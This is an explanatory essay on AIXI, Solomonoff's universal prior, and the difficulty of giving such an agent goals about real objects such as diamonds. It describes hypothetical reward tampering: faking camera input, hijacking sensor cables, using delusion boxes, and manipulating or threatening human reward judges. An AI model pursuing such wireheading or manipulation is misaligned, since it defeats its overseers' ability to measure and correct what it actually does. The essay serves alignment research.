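# AIXI's hypothesis space and the problem of specifying goals about real objects

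## What does AIXI count as a hypothesis about the world?

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal agent that acts, observes the results and tries to collect as much reward as it can in an environment it initially knows nothing about. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced it in 2000 by combining decision theory, the study of how to choose well given the odds, with Ray Solomonoff's 1964 theory of prediction, which supplies the odds. AIXI needs more computation than any computer could perform, but theorists use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) still treats it as the strongest known theoretical upper bound on machine intelligence.

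AIXI counts every computer program as a hypothesis about the world, and the only test of a program is whether it predicts the right observations and rewards. This makes AIXI very general, but it also makes it hard to give such an agent a goal about real objects, such as diamonds or people. The goal has to refer to something in the agent's model, and a program may represent a diamond in any form or not at all. A model's ontology is the kinds of things that make it up, such as atoms, fields or causes. Ontology identification is the problem of finding which part of an agent's model represents a given thing in the world.

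### Programs and Solomonoff's prior

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape by following a finite table of rules. A universal Turing machine can reproduce the output of any other Turing machine when given a description of that machine followed by its input. This description is called a program, and it is a finite string of bits. A language is Turing-complete if it can express every program that a Turing machine can run, as ordinary programming languages can when given unlimited memory.

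A sequence of observations is computable if some program prints it, as a short program can print the digits of π. Solomonoff's theory assumes that a computable process generates the data. Sterkenburg (2026) points out in *Solomonoff induction* that this is a substantive assumption about nature, perhaps that physics is computable, and that it is hard to evaluate.

Given the assumption, Solomonoff took every program as a possible explanation of the data and gave the shorter ones more weight. Fix a universal machine U and feed it random bits from a fair coin. The probability that its output begins with the string x is, in the notation of Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*:

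$$\xi(x)=\sum_{p\,:\,U(p)=x*}2^{-\ell(p)}$$

This sum, called the universal prior, runs over the programs p whose output starts with x, and ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. A program of n bits has weight 2⁻ⁿ because that is the chance that n fair coin flips produce its bits. The sum leaves out any program that merely adds unneeded bits to a shorter one, so the weights never add up to more than 1.

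Suppose only three programs exist. Program A is 3 bits long and prints 0000… forever. Program B is 5 bits long and prints 010101… forever. Program C is 6 bits long and prints 0101 followed by endless 1s. Their weights are 1/8, 1/32 and 1/64, a ratio of 8 to 2 to 1, so before any data arrive A has a probability of 8/11, or about 73 per cent. All three predict 0 for the first bit, so seeing a 0 doesn't change their probabilities. If the second bit is 1, A is ruled out, and B and C keep their ratio of 2 to 1. Both also fit a third bit of 0 and a fourth of 1. For the fifth bit, B predicts 0 and C predicts 1, so the forecast is 0 with probability 2/3. It favours the regular pattern only because C is one bit longer than B. If the fifth bit is 0, only B remains.

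When every program is included, the elimination never finishes, because there are always longer programs that agree with the data so far and diverge later. Other longer programs never diverge. Suppose a program D, 8 bits long, also prints 010101… but does so by simulating a pendulum and reporting which side it is on. D starts with an eighth of B's weight and keeps that ratio however much data arrives, because the two programs make the same predictions.

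The universal prior is attractive because it limits prediction errors. The Kolmogorov complexity of a sequence, K, is the length of the shortest program that prints it. That program contributes 2 to the power minus K to the sum, so the total probability that ξ gives to the true sequence can never fall below 2 to the power minus K. Whenever ξ favours the wrong bit, it has given the right one a probability of at most one half, so the probability it assigns to the true sequence so far falls by at least half. That can happen at most K times. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives this bound for every deterministic computable sequence. For example, if the shortest program has 100 bits, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes over an infinite future. Hutter gives a similar result for random processes, where the gap between the predicted and true probabilities shrinks to zero.

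However, no computer can calculate ξ exactly. Sterkenburg presents a short argument, which goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, that any predictor this good must be incomputable. Given any computable predictor, we can build a sequence by always choosing as the next bit one to which the predictor gives a probability of at most one half. The sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never learns to predict it.

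All these weights depend on the choice of U. The invariance theorem limits the damage: for any two universal machines U and V there is a constant c such that

$$|K_U(x)-K_V(x)|\le c\quad\text{for every } x.$$

This is because U can run an interpreter for V. If the interpreter takes 500 bits, every program for V becomes a program for U that is 500 bits longer, and the bound on the number of mistakes rises by at most 500. But Sterkenburg notes that the constant holds only once both machines are fixed. For a given sequence, someone who chooses the machines afterwards can make the difference as large as they like. For any two versions of Solomonoff's predictor, there are also sequences on which their predictions never converge.

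### From prediction to action

AIXI works in cycles. In cycle k it takes an action a_k and receives a percept, which consists of an observation o_k, such as a camera image, and a number r_k, the reward. Its life lasts m cycles. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line:

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_kr_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_mr_m}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

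The equation is easiest to read from the right. The last sum runs over every program q that, given the actions a_1 to a_m as input, prints exactly the percepts o_1r_1 to o_mr_m. This is Solomonoff's prior with actions added, and it measures how plausible one complete history is, past and future together. The past part is what AIXI has already done and received, so the sum excludes any program that got an earlier percept wrong. The square bracket contains the future reward. The sums over o and r average that reward across the possible future percepts, giving more weight to more plausible futures. Each "max" picks the best action at its time step. Sums and maxima alternate because the agent will see each percept before it has to choose again, much as a chess player plans a separate reply to each move the opponent might make. The "arg max" returns the action with the highest score, and AIXI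 takes it.

Suppose one cycle remains and two programs still fit AIXI's history, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their weights are 4 to 1. The 10-bit program predicts a reward of 1 for pulling the left lever and 0 for the right. The 12-bit program predicts 0 for the left and 3 for the right. Left scores 4 × 1 and right scores 1 × 3, so AIXI pulls the left lever. If the 12-bit program predicted 5 for the right lever instead of 3, AIXI would pull that one, even though the program that predicts 0 for it is four times as probable.

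A hypothesis is a program that takes actions and returns percepts. The reward is part of the output, so Genewein and colleagues describe each hypothesis as combining the way the environment changes with the rule that determines reward. AIXI starts out uncertain about both. The definition doesn't require a program to contain objects, places or causes.

Hutter's 2003 treatment depicts the agent and environment as two Turing machines joined by a pair of tapes, with each machine reading what the other writes. Each machine also has a private work tape for what Hutter calls its "secrets". Any model of the world that a program keeps is on its work tape, and the formula for AIXI has no term for that tape. In the 2012 overview, Hutter writes, "Any *ontology* is implicit in these programs."

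AIXI is incomputable because the universal prior is. Hutter proposed a bounded version, AIXI-tl, which considers only policies (programs for choosing actions) of at most l bits and runs each for at most t steps per cycle. Each policy outputs an action and an estimate of the reward the policy will earn. AIXI-tl keeps only the policies for which a proof of limited length shows that these estimates never exceed the true expected reward, then takes the action with the highest estimate. AIXI-tl is computable but impractical, because the work per cycle is on the order of t times 2^l, and 2^l is a 302-digit number when l is only 1,000.

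Writers on ontology identification usually use the name AIXI-tl for a simpler design, which Hutter also describes. This design is the AIXI formula with its last sum restricted to environment programs of at most l bits and t steps. The difference matters little for goals about objects, because under either design environment programs count only through the percepts they print.

### How much the choice of machine matters

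A poor choice of universal machine causes a predictor to make only a bounded number of extra mistakes. Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that an agent has no such guarantee. Their main construction, the "dogmatic prior", starts with any computable policy. It defines an environment that behaves exactly like the ordinary mixture ξ as long as the agent follows that policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The prior assigns this punishing environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2, for some small ε. It is still a universal prior because every computable environment keeps some weight.

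While the agent obeys the policy, the punishing environment and the ordinary mixture predict the same percepts, so no evidence can shift weight from one to the other. Because rewards lie between 0 and 1, departing from the policy is worth at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. AIXI will therefore follow the policy as long as its expected reward for doing so exceeds ε. With ε at 0.01, the punishing environment permanently keeps about 99 per cent of the probability. Leike and Hutter give the example of a policy that correctly predicts only every third bit of a sequence. AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior would keep following that policy, even though random guessing would do better.

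Such priors are hard to exclude for being too complicated, because running the ordinary machine on the machine that produces this one takes only about 7 extra bits when ε is 0.01. A second construction, for an agent with a finite lifetime, scrambles the actions so that they have no effect on the expected percepts, which makes every policy equally good.

The dogmatic agent does not explore enough to take the one action that would show the threat to be empty. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) restates the result and names Thompson sampling as a remedy. In Thompson sampling, the agent occasionally draws a hypothesis at random, weighted by probability, and acts as if it were true. Leike and Hutter are warier of exploration in general. One exploring agent they discuss must take actions it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. No one has found a criterion for a "natural"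 universal machine, either. One can require the chosen machine to have a short interpreter on some reference machine, but then one must justify the reference machine.

The choice of language for AIXI's hypotheses matters, and no option is neutral. This weakens the objection that choosing a language for its readability would be arbitrary. However, Genewein and colleagues warn that restricting the set of hypotheses brings in strong additional assumptions, at least implicitly.

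A bad prior harms AIXI's predictions less than its actions. If a computable process generates the percepts, AIXI's forecasts converge on the true probabilities along the course of action it takes. It may not learn what would have happened had it acted otherwise, so the dogmatic agent can predict well and still behave badly.

Another limit on this theorem matters more for goals about objects. The "true environment" to which the forecasts converge is a function μ that gives the probability of each string of percepts for each string of actions. μ leaves out any fact about the world that makes no difference to any percept. Convergence therefore means agreement about percepts, such as the next camera image, and leaves open whether the programs with most of the weight contain anything like atoms, let alone in what format. For example, B and D, the two programs that print 010101…, satisfy the theorem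 equally well, although only D has a pendulum in it.

### The diamond maximiser

Researchers in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, have a standard test case for this gap. The task is to write a diamond maximiser, a program that, given unlimited computing power, would turn as much of the physical universe as possible into diamond.

The goal is deliberately simple. The amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to four other carbon atoms. Human welfare is harder to define because human values are complex, and one could always blame a failure on a bad definition of welfare. The task also assumes that the agent's processor is separate from the physical world, that the agent need not reason about itself, and that it meets no other agents of its own kind. The remaining difficulty is making the goal refer to the actual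 carbon atoms.

Rewarding AIXI for the diamonds it sees would not guarantee that it makes real ones. Suppose a webcam is connected to a routine that recognises diamonds in images and sets the reward in proportion to the amount of diamond in view. AIXI would look for the actions with the highest expected reward, and those need not produce any diamonds. It could hold a photograph in front of the lens, or build a machine that takes over the camera's cable and sends AIXI pictures of diamonds indefinitely. If one plan leads to a real heap of diamonds and another to a screen that produces the same percepts, the formula gives both plans the same score, and the screen is probably easier to produce. A diamond buried on the far side of the Moon, where no camera will ever record it, adds nothing to the score.

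Having a human judge control the reward does not solve the problem, because the reward then depends on the judge's decisions. Hutter foresaw in 2003 that a sufficiently intelligent agent might raise its reward by manipulating or threatening its human teachers. He was less worried that AIXI would tamper directly with the reward signal. He thought that where reward serves the agent's survival, tampering would be unlikely to help it survive for long, so AIXI would probably resist it. That argument may hold in some environments, but even an AIXI that never tampered with anything would still be maximising a function of its percepts. It would make diamonds only where making them was the best way to get the reward.

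Better cameras and more honest judges only make the evidence harder to fake. To pursue the diamonds themselves, the agent would have to score what its programs represent as well as what they output.

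## Can AIXI be given a goal about the world instead of a reward?

Formally, AIXI can be given a goal about the world instead of a reward. Two small changes to its equation produce an agent that scores what its programs contain, without changing its beliefs or how it plans, but someone still has to write the scoring function.

### From rewards to programs

Write e_k for the percept o_k r_k, and ξ(e_1..e_m | a_1..a_m) for the last sum in the AIXI equation, the total weight of the programs that fit a complete history of actions and percepts. Each history then contributes

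$$[r_k+\dots+r_m]\;\xi(e_1..e_m\mid a_1..a_m)$$

to the calculation that picks the next action. To change the agent's goal, we change the square bracket.

Anja Heinisch proposed a replacement in 2012, as a visiting fellow at the Singularity Institute, an AI research organisation. Because a clever agent can manipulate whoever controls its reward, Heinisch dropped the reward and used a utility function u, which assigns a number to every possible history:

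$$u(a_1e_1..a_me_m)\;\xi(e_1..e_m\mid a_1..a_m)$$

Reward is the special case in which u adds up the rewards in the history. Other choices of u could require camera images of a diamond from several angles, or subtract points for touching the camera's cable. Heinisch called this approach strictly safer than using rewards, but also strictly harder, because the designers must settle the whole function in advance.

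However, u still depends only on the agent's own actions and percepts. Alex Mennen (2012), in *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, pointed out that u could penalise actions that look like tampering, but the agent would exploit any flaw in the penalty. The designers would have to know in advance which long sequences of motor commands end in a fake. The same commands might also produce a real heap of diamonds under one program and a picture of a heap under another. If the percepts match, u must give both cases the same number.

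Mennen's own proposal starts from the observation that the program the world runs on, together with the agent's actions, determines everything that happens. Utility should therefore take those two things as its inputs. The formula above has no place for an individual program, because ξ has already added the programs together. But every program in that sum prints the same percepts and so the same rewards, which means we can multiply the bracket through:

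$$[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}=\sum_{q}\,[r_k+\dots+r_m]\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Now each program has its own term, and a function of the program can take the place of the reward. Call this function W (Mennen writes U, the letter that already stands for the universal machine). The whole agent becomes

$$a_k:=\arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\;\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1..a_m)=e_1..e_m}W(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

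The programs are deterministic, so q and the actions determine every percept and every intermediate state of q's work tape. W therefore doesn't need the percepts as an input. It can run q, read the tape at each step and return, for example, the number of diamonds represented there.

Suppose one cycle remains and two programs fit the past, one of 10 bits and one of 12, so their weights are 4 to 1. The agent can press a red button or a blue one. Both programs predict that the red button will produce an image of 100 diamonds. In the 10-bit program, the button starts a machine that makes 100 real diamonds, while in the 12-bit program it only switches on a screen. Both programs also predict that the blue button will make 90 real diamonds and an image of them. An agent that is rewarded for the number of diamonds in view presses red, because 100 is more than 90. Mennen's agent expects an average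 of (4 × 100 + 1 × 0)/5 = 80 real diamonds from red and 90 from blue, so it presses blue.

### The delusion box

Mennen wrote that with this formula there is "no danger of the agent wireheading". Wireheading means getting the signal of success without succeeding. The name comes from experiments in which rats neglected to eat because they could stimulate their own pleasure centres through a wire.

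*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) introduced the standard model of the problem, the delusion box. The model splits the environment into an inner environment and a box that sits between the inner environment and the agent. The inner environment sends out an observation, the box applies a function d to it, and the agent receives the result. At the start d changes nothing, but the agent chooses d as part of each action, so it can make itself see whatever it likes.

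For an agent that maximises reward, let P be its probability that such a box exists, and let r̄ be the average reward it expects without using the box. The maximum reward is 1. Using the box is worth at least P, because if the box exists the agent can set its reward to 1. Not using it is worth at most P r̄ + (1 − P). The agent will therefore use the box once

$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

If honest work earns 0.5 on average, the agent needs to be only two-thirds sure that the box exists. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent can become as sure as necessary by exploring.

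They argue similarly, without claiming full proofs, about agents with other aims. An agent whose goal is a certain pattern of observations programs the box to display that pattern. An agent that seeks correct predictions makes the box output something easy to predict. Only an agent that seeks knowledge avoids constant use of the box, since a signal it wrote itself rules out few hypotheses. All these aims are functions of the history, so replacing reward with a utility over histories does not by itself remove the motive to tamper.

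Suppose an agent using Mennen's formula compares a plan that makes 10 diamonds with one that programs the box to show 1,000. A program that models the box also models the inner environment behind it. W counts the diamonds in that inner environment, so it returns 10 for the first plan and 0 for the second. The faked image adds nothing because the score is no longer calculated from percepts. The agent uses percepts only as evidence about which programs to believe.

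Heinisch replied to Mennen that this works only if W can specify which combinations of program and actions contain delusion boxes, and called it "the same problem, just phrased differently". Mennen thought AIXI would handle this easily, because it considers both a program and any other program that imitates its signals while doing something else in the background. AIXI will give weight to both programs, but that only settles what it believes, and W must still assign the right value to each. If W counts image data on a screen as diamonds, the agent will make screens instead of diamonds.

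Some functions of the world's state reward tampering directly. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) describes a utility function that depends on the reward signal after the delusion has acted on it, so its value is highest in states where the delusion holds the signal at 1. This function could serve as W in Mennen's formula, which removes the motive to tamper only when W measures the right part of the program.

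### Why both kinds of utility allow the same choices

For every agent with a utility of the form W, there is an agent with a utility of the form u that always chooses the same actions, and vice versa. So u can express every goal that W can. The proof uses only the formulas above.

A program q and a sequence of actions a_1..a_m produce exactly one history, so for any utility u over histories, we can define W(q, a_1..a_m) as the value of u for that history. W then has the same value for every program in the inner sum for a given history, so the sum equals that value times ξ, which is Heinisch's formula.

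For the other direction, start with any W. For each history h, let Q(h) be the set of programs that print its percepts in response to its actions, and define

$$u(h)=\frac{1}{\xi(h)}\sum_{q\in Q(h)}W(q,a_1..a_m)\,2^{-\ell(q)}$$

where ξ(h) is the total weight of Q(h). Multiplying u(h) by ξ(h) gives back Mennen's inner sum. Every history therefore makes the same contribution under both formulas. The sums and maxima are also the same, so both agents choose the same action. Heinisch and Mennen worked out this conversion in the comments on Mennen's post.

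The new u is the weighted average of W over the programs that fit the history. In the two-button example, u is 80 for the history that ends with the red button and 90 for the one that ends with the blue. A utility over histories can therefore capture a goal about real diamonds, but only because someone has already specified how many diamonds each program contains.

The equivalence also shows that u has the drawback of mixing the agent's values with its beliefs. If the designers changed the ratio of the two programs' weights from 4:1 to 1:1, the correct u for the red button would fall from 80 to 50, but W would not change.

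The conversion also makes the utility function harder to compute. A function is lower semicomputable if some program can approach its value from below with estimates that never fall. ξ is lower semicomputable because a computer can run all programs in parallel and add the weight of each one that prints the right percepts. Even if W is also lower semicomputable, the converted u may not be, because its formula divides by ξ. In the example, the computer might first confirm that the 10-bit program fits the history and estimate u at 100. When it later confirms the 12-bit program, the estimate drops to 80. The estimates still converge, but they can move in either direction, so no one can tell whether the current one is too high or too low. Converting u to W doesn't cause this problem because it involves no division.

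### Conditions on the utility function

Mennen assumes that W is bounded, so its values stay between two fixed numbers. A plain count of diamonds violates this assumption. Adding 20 bits to a program divides its weight by about a million but can multiply the number of diamonds in it by far more, because a few symbols can name an enormous number. The terms in the sum can then grow without limit. *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI* (2009) shows that, under fairly broad assumptions, expected utility is undefined for an agent of this kind if its utility is unbounded.

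A diamond maximiser could use a bounded score such as D/(D + N), where D is the number of diamonds and N is a huge constant. The score rises with every extra diamond, but once D is far above N, the agent gains little from making more and will take almost no risk to do so.

An agent with an infinite lifetime may have no optimal policy without a further condition on its utility function. Mennen gives the example of an agent that can output a or b. If it outputs its first b at step n, its utility is 1 − 1/n, and if it outputs a forever, its utility is 0. The agent always does better by waiting one more step before its first b, but if it always waits, it gets nothing. A diamond maximiser that could always postpone production to build more factories would face the same problem. Mennen therefore requires that the utilities of two action sequences approach each other as the sequences agree for more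 and more steps, which guarantees that an optimal policy exists. Without that condition, the agent can still pick a policy whose value is within some tiny amount of the upper limit and follow it forever.

In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) rigorously define AIXI for any continuous utility function over histories and show that an optimal policy exists. Their continuity requirement is essentially Mennen's condition. They also address programs that stop printing percepts partway through. No algorithm can remove all such programs from the mixture, so the agent's forecasts include histories that end early, and a general utility function has to account for them.

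One interpretation treats the break as the agent's death. Wyeth and Hutter illustrate it with an environment where action 1 is safe and gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but ends the interaction half the time. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2^(-t). Always choosing action 1 has an expected value of 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing action 2, because the agent probably won't survive long enough to collect much.

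Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that these breaks usually correspond to death. They propose treating them as ignorance about how the history continues and scoring each plan by its worst possible continuation. If rewards are never negative and can be 0, this gives the same value as the death interpretation, because the worst continuation gives no further reward. If the utility is continuous and lower semicomputable, the value of a plan is also lower semicomputable under their proposal, which is not always true under the death interpretation. They acknowledge that ignorance alone does not justify assuming the worst.

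Wyeth and Hutter say their proposal covers Mennen's, among others. By the equivalence above, this is right for choices of action. But their utility functions still take histories as inputs, so someone must write W and average it over the programs before their theory can handle a goal about diamonds. That average may not be lower semicomputable, and if it isn't, their result about computing the value of a plan would not apply.

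### Attaching a goal to a learned model

Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, had already tried to connect a goal to the internals of a model that the agent learns. Hibbard compares this to caring about dogs that are out of sight in the kitchen. The owner judges how they are from a mental model, and has a reason to avoid anything that would make that model inaccurate.

Hibbard's agent does not average over all programs. It picks the single most probable one, q₀, given its history h. These programs can involve chance, so the history may not settle what state the model is in. The agent therefore averages over the possible sequences z of hidden states:

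$$u(h)=\sum_{z}P(z\mid h,q_0)\;u_{q_0}(h,z)$$

Hibbard worked through a small example in which the environment has three true-or-false variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is true if exactly one of the previous r and v was true, except that 1 per cent of the time the result flips. The agent sees s and v but never r. It can also use a delusion box to replace both observations with values it chooses. Its utility is 1 when one of its actions matches r, and 0 otherwise.

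The agent has yet to learn its model, so the designers refer to r as "the environment variable that is not observed". During a training period, the agent sees the two visible variables go through a seven-step cycle. Two true-or-false variables have only four combined states, so the model needs a third. Hibbard's computer search through 1,458 candidates found that only the true rules, written in either of two equivalent orders, reproduce the cycle. The learned model is therefore very likely to contain exactly one unseen variable, which the goal refers to.

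Hibbard then proved that this agent won't use the box. To match r, the agent has to estimate it from what it sees, and each step without real observations adds another 1 per cent chance that the cycle has shifted. In a second example, where the goal concerns a variable the agent can see, using the box lowers the average utility from 0.875 to 0.5. The agent therefore has a positive reason to keep its sensors working, which goes further than Mennen's point that the agent gains nothing from a false image. This reason disappears in a deterministic world, where an agent with an accurate model doesn't need further observations.

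The goal attaches so easily because of the language the agent uses to write its model. Hibbard used a dynamic Bayesian network, a list of variables with a rule for how each depends on the others and on chance. Each variable has its own entry in the list, and only one is hidden. For real environments, Hibbard suggests describing the target with text, images and recordings, such as a person's name, address and photographs, and assumes that a recognition algorithm will find the matching structure. If the description matches nothing in the model, the agent fails or keeps learning in case a match appears. Hibbard says that designers who know nothing about the environment cannot define this kind of utility function.

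### When the true world is not among the programs

Mennen's argument assumes that the world itself runs on one of the programs in the sum. This may be false, because physics may not be computable. Even if it is, a world that contains the agent may be too complex for the agent's hypotheses. No program can fully simulate a world that contains AIXI, because AIXI is incomputable. The bounded version, limited to environment programs of at most t steps, has a similar problem, because a world containing the computer that runs all those programs takes more than t steps to simulate.

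Despite this, AIXI forecasts percepts almost as well as the best computable method, whatever the world is like, because every such method has some fixed share of the weight in the mixture. Wyeth and Hutter note that one can regard the mixture as a practical way to combine predictions without believing that any hypothesis in it is true. But W only receives approximations of the true world as inputs. The agent gave these approximations their weight because they predict percepts well, and they may still be inaccurate about diamonds.

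Suppose the chemistry of the real world is too intricate for any program in the sum, and the agent's instruments can't distinguish diamond from cubic zirconia, a cheap stone that looks like it. The best approximations might represent every clear, hard stone as carbon atoms with four bonds each. The agent would then fill warehouses with cubic zirconia, even though the programs' predictions are right and W correctly counts the carbon atoms they represent. Maximising W makes such errors worse, because the plans with the highest W tend to be those for which the approximation overcounts.

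A program with no diamonds in it cannot change the choice between plans if W is 0 for that program whatever the agent does, because the program then adds nothing to any plan's score. The harm comes from programs that contain something W counts as diamond but misrepresent how much of it a plan would produce.

This objection does not defeat the diamond maximiser as a theoretical exercise, because the exercise places the agent's processor outside the physical world. If we also assume that physics is computable, the sum includes the true program. But an agent that someone might build would have its processor inside the physical world. We could require W to change only slightly when a model is slightly wrong, but the models would then have to be close to the truth in how many diamonds they contain, and the evidence favours models only for being close in what the camera shows.

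Even if the sum includes the true program, someone still has to write W, which in Mennen's formula must determine everything that happens in a program and how desirable it is. In chess the designers know the environment completely, so they can write the utility function by hand. For AIXI they would have to write W before the agent had observed anything, and W would have to identify the diamonds in any program, from work tapes whose format nobody chose. Heinisch had conceded that saying "we can just define" a utility function hides "the really hard question" of how to recognise and describe the things we value, a question Mennen's formula leaves entirely to W.

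## Why is there no general rule for finding diamonds inside a program?

Mennen's formula needs a function W that takes any program AIXI might consider and returns the number of diamonds in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher in AI alignment, argues in Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* that "there is no general rule" for getting from a program that predicts the percepts to a statement about diamonds or carbon atoms. (Arbital was a website of explanatory articles.)

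### The black-box argument

AIXI tests a program only by the percepts it outputs, which gives that output a known meaning. If the agent has a webcam, the output has to match the data the webcam sends, so the designers know that a certain stretch of bits is a prediction of the next image.

Two programs can produce the same output and still differ inside. For example, two programs might both print 010101… forever, but only one of them does it by simulating a pendulum.

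The test also doesn't specify how a program represents the world internally. One program might keep a list of atoms with their coordinates, while another might store the same facts in compressed form. Even if a program contains a model of the world accurate down to the last atom, the designers don't know where on the work tape to find it or how it encodes carbon. Some good predictors may not describe the agent's surroundings directly, for instance if they simulate a distant civilisation that does the predicting.

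If W depends only on a program's output, it can't distinguish programs that print the same percepts. A W that reads the work tape must be written for a particular format, and AIXI's programs have no format in common. AIXI's hypothesis space also includes every opaque hypothesis, meaning a program that predicts well but does not represent the relevant objects in any known format.

In the Arbital article, Yudkowsky separates this problem from uncertainty about what diamonds are. We define a carbon atom by its six protons and a proton by its quarks, but physicists may find something more fundamental than quarks. Even if we had a complete and correct physics and knew what a diamond is made of, we still wouldn't know where a given program stores one.

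### A diamond in a closed box

The output can be the same whether or not the diamond still exists. For example, a camera points down at an open box with a diamond in it. After the first image, the lid closes and locks permanently. At every later step, the agent can wait or press a button that heats the box until the diamond burns away. The camera shows the same closed lid in both cases, and the reward is always 0.

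At least four programs predict these percepts perfectly. The bit program keeps a 1 in cell 7 of its work tape while the diamond exists, and changes it to 0 when the agent presses the button. The inverted program does the same with the two digits swapped. The vanishing program also uses 1 for a diamond, but changes cell 7 to 0 as soon as the lid locks, as if the diamond had ceased to exist. The lookup table program stores one image for each step and prints them in order, and nothing in it corresponds to a diamond.

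| Program | Cell 7 if the agent waits | Cell 7 if it presses | Diamonds if it waits | Diamonds if it presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bit program | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inverted program | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vanishing program | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lookup table | part of an image | part of an image | none represented | none represented |

If W returned the number in cell 7, it would count diamonds correctly in the bit program and the vanishing program. But if the inverted program had all the weight, W would return 0 for waiting and 1 for pressing the button, so the agent would burn the diamond. With the lookup table, W might count a stray bit of an image as a diamond.

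We can fill in the last two columns only because we know what each program's cell 7 is meant to represent. AIXI's programs come without such explanations. The bit program could, with exactly the same code, record whether the button is still unpressed in a world that never had a diamond.

AIXI's preference for short programs doesn't determine the format. Swapping the two digits need not make a program longer, so the bit program and the inverted program can have the same weight forever. The shortest program that fits these percepts probably has no cell for the diamond and just prints the first image and then the lid. If the rules for cell 7 take up 15 bits, this program has about 33,000 times the weight of the bit program, and more images of the lid can't change that ratio. In a richer environment, such as one where the lid might open later, a program needs extra bits to record whether the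 diamond is still there, but that record can be in any format.

A preference for short explanations can also favour a false story about the diamond. The forum post *How do low level hypotheses constrain high level ones?* describes Alice and Bob looking for the shortest explanation of why a diamond has disappeared from a museum. Bob suspects one of the city's four diamond thieves. Alice suggests that the diamond spontaneously ceased to exist, which is shorter because she doesn't have to name a thief. Bob then adds the results of every physics experiment to the data. Alice responds with the standard model of particle physics plus an exception for the diamond, which is still shorter than the standard model plus a thief.

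Alice wins because neither friend has the reasoning power to work out from physics who took the diamond. AIXI has no such limit. If a program's physical laws and starting conditions already lead to the theft, including the thief takes no extra bits, but adding an exception for the diamond does. Similarly, a program with realistic physics would need a special rule to make the diamond in the closed box vanish. The universal prior may therefore handle vanishing diamonds fairly well, but it doesn't help find the diamonds that remain inside a program.

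### What Rice's theorem covers

Rice's theorem might seem to explain why there is no general rule. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the theorem shows that every non-trivial property of the behaviour of programs is undecidable. This means that if some programs have a property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly determine for every program whether it has that property.

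No algorithm can determine, for every program, whether it will ever print a picture of a diamond. Such an algorithm would also solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program finishes, and no algorithm can solve that problem. For any program X, we can write a new program that runs X without printing anything and then, if X finishes, prints a picture of a diamond. The new program prints the picture exactly when X finishes, so determining whether it prints the picture would also determine whether X finishes.

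"Behaviour" here means the relation between a program's inputs and outputs. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) explains that the properties in Rice's theorem do not depend on how a program is written. In *A Second Step Towards Complexity-Theoretic Analogs of Rice's Theorem*, Hemaspaandra and Rothe call programs "completely nontransparent" because of the theorem, but add that it does not cover what a machine does while it runs. For example, we can decide whether a program runs for at least seven steps on the input 1776 by running it and counting.

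A program's inputs and outputs don't determine how many diamonds it contains. The bit program and the vanishing program print the same images whatever the agent does, but only the bit program still has a diamond after the lid locks. Rice's theorem therefore doesn't apply. We can find out what cell 7 contains at step 5 by running the program until it prints its fifth image and then reading the cell. The difficulty is knowing that cell 7 is the right place to look and what a 1 there means.

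More computing power would remove undecidability, but W would still need a rule for identifying which marks on the tape stand for diamonds. The simpler version of AIXI-tl runs each program for at most t steps, so a computer could print a complete record of every cell at every step. We could also give AIXI a device that solves the halting problem, since AIXI is incomputable anyway. Neither change would supply the rule.

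Underdetermination is a different problem again. It means that the evidence doesn't settle which program is true, just as images of the lid fit both the bit program and the vanishing program. W can be used without knowing which program is true. If it can count the diamonds in both, Mennen's formula averages the counts, as in the two-button example, and the agent waits. But even if someone reliable gave the designers the code of the true program, they would still have to find the diamond on its tape.

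### Why it is not enough that some mapping exists

One candidate for a general rule is that a program contains a diamond whenever some mapping translates the program's states into those of a diamond. Philosophers have considered a similar definition of when a physical object performs a computation, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* calls the simple mapping account. On this account, an object performs a computation if we can match its physical states to the computation's states so that each physical state leads to the one matched with the computation's next state.

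The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that an object has to meet almost no conditions to implement a computation. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) explains his construction, which divides a rock's history from 12:00 to 12:07 into seven one-minute stages. Putnam assumes that the rock's exact physical state never repeats, so no state belongs to two stages. For a machine that alternates between two states, A and B, A stands for any state the rock is in during minutes 1, 3, 5 and 7, and B stands for any state it is in during minutes 2, 4 and 6. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the machine does. The same method works for any machine with finitely many states and no inputs.

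We can treat the lookup table in the same way. To print the right image, it has to count the steps, so its state never repeats. We can let every count from 2 to 50 mean "diamond" and every later count mean "no diamond", or the reverse. By this test, the table contains a diamond at whatever times we choose.

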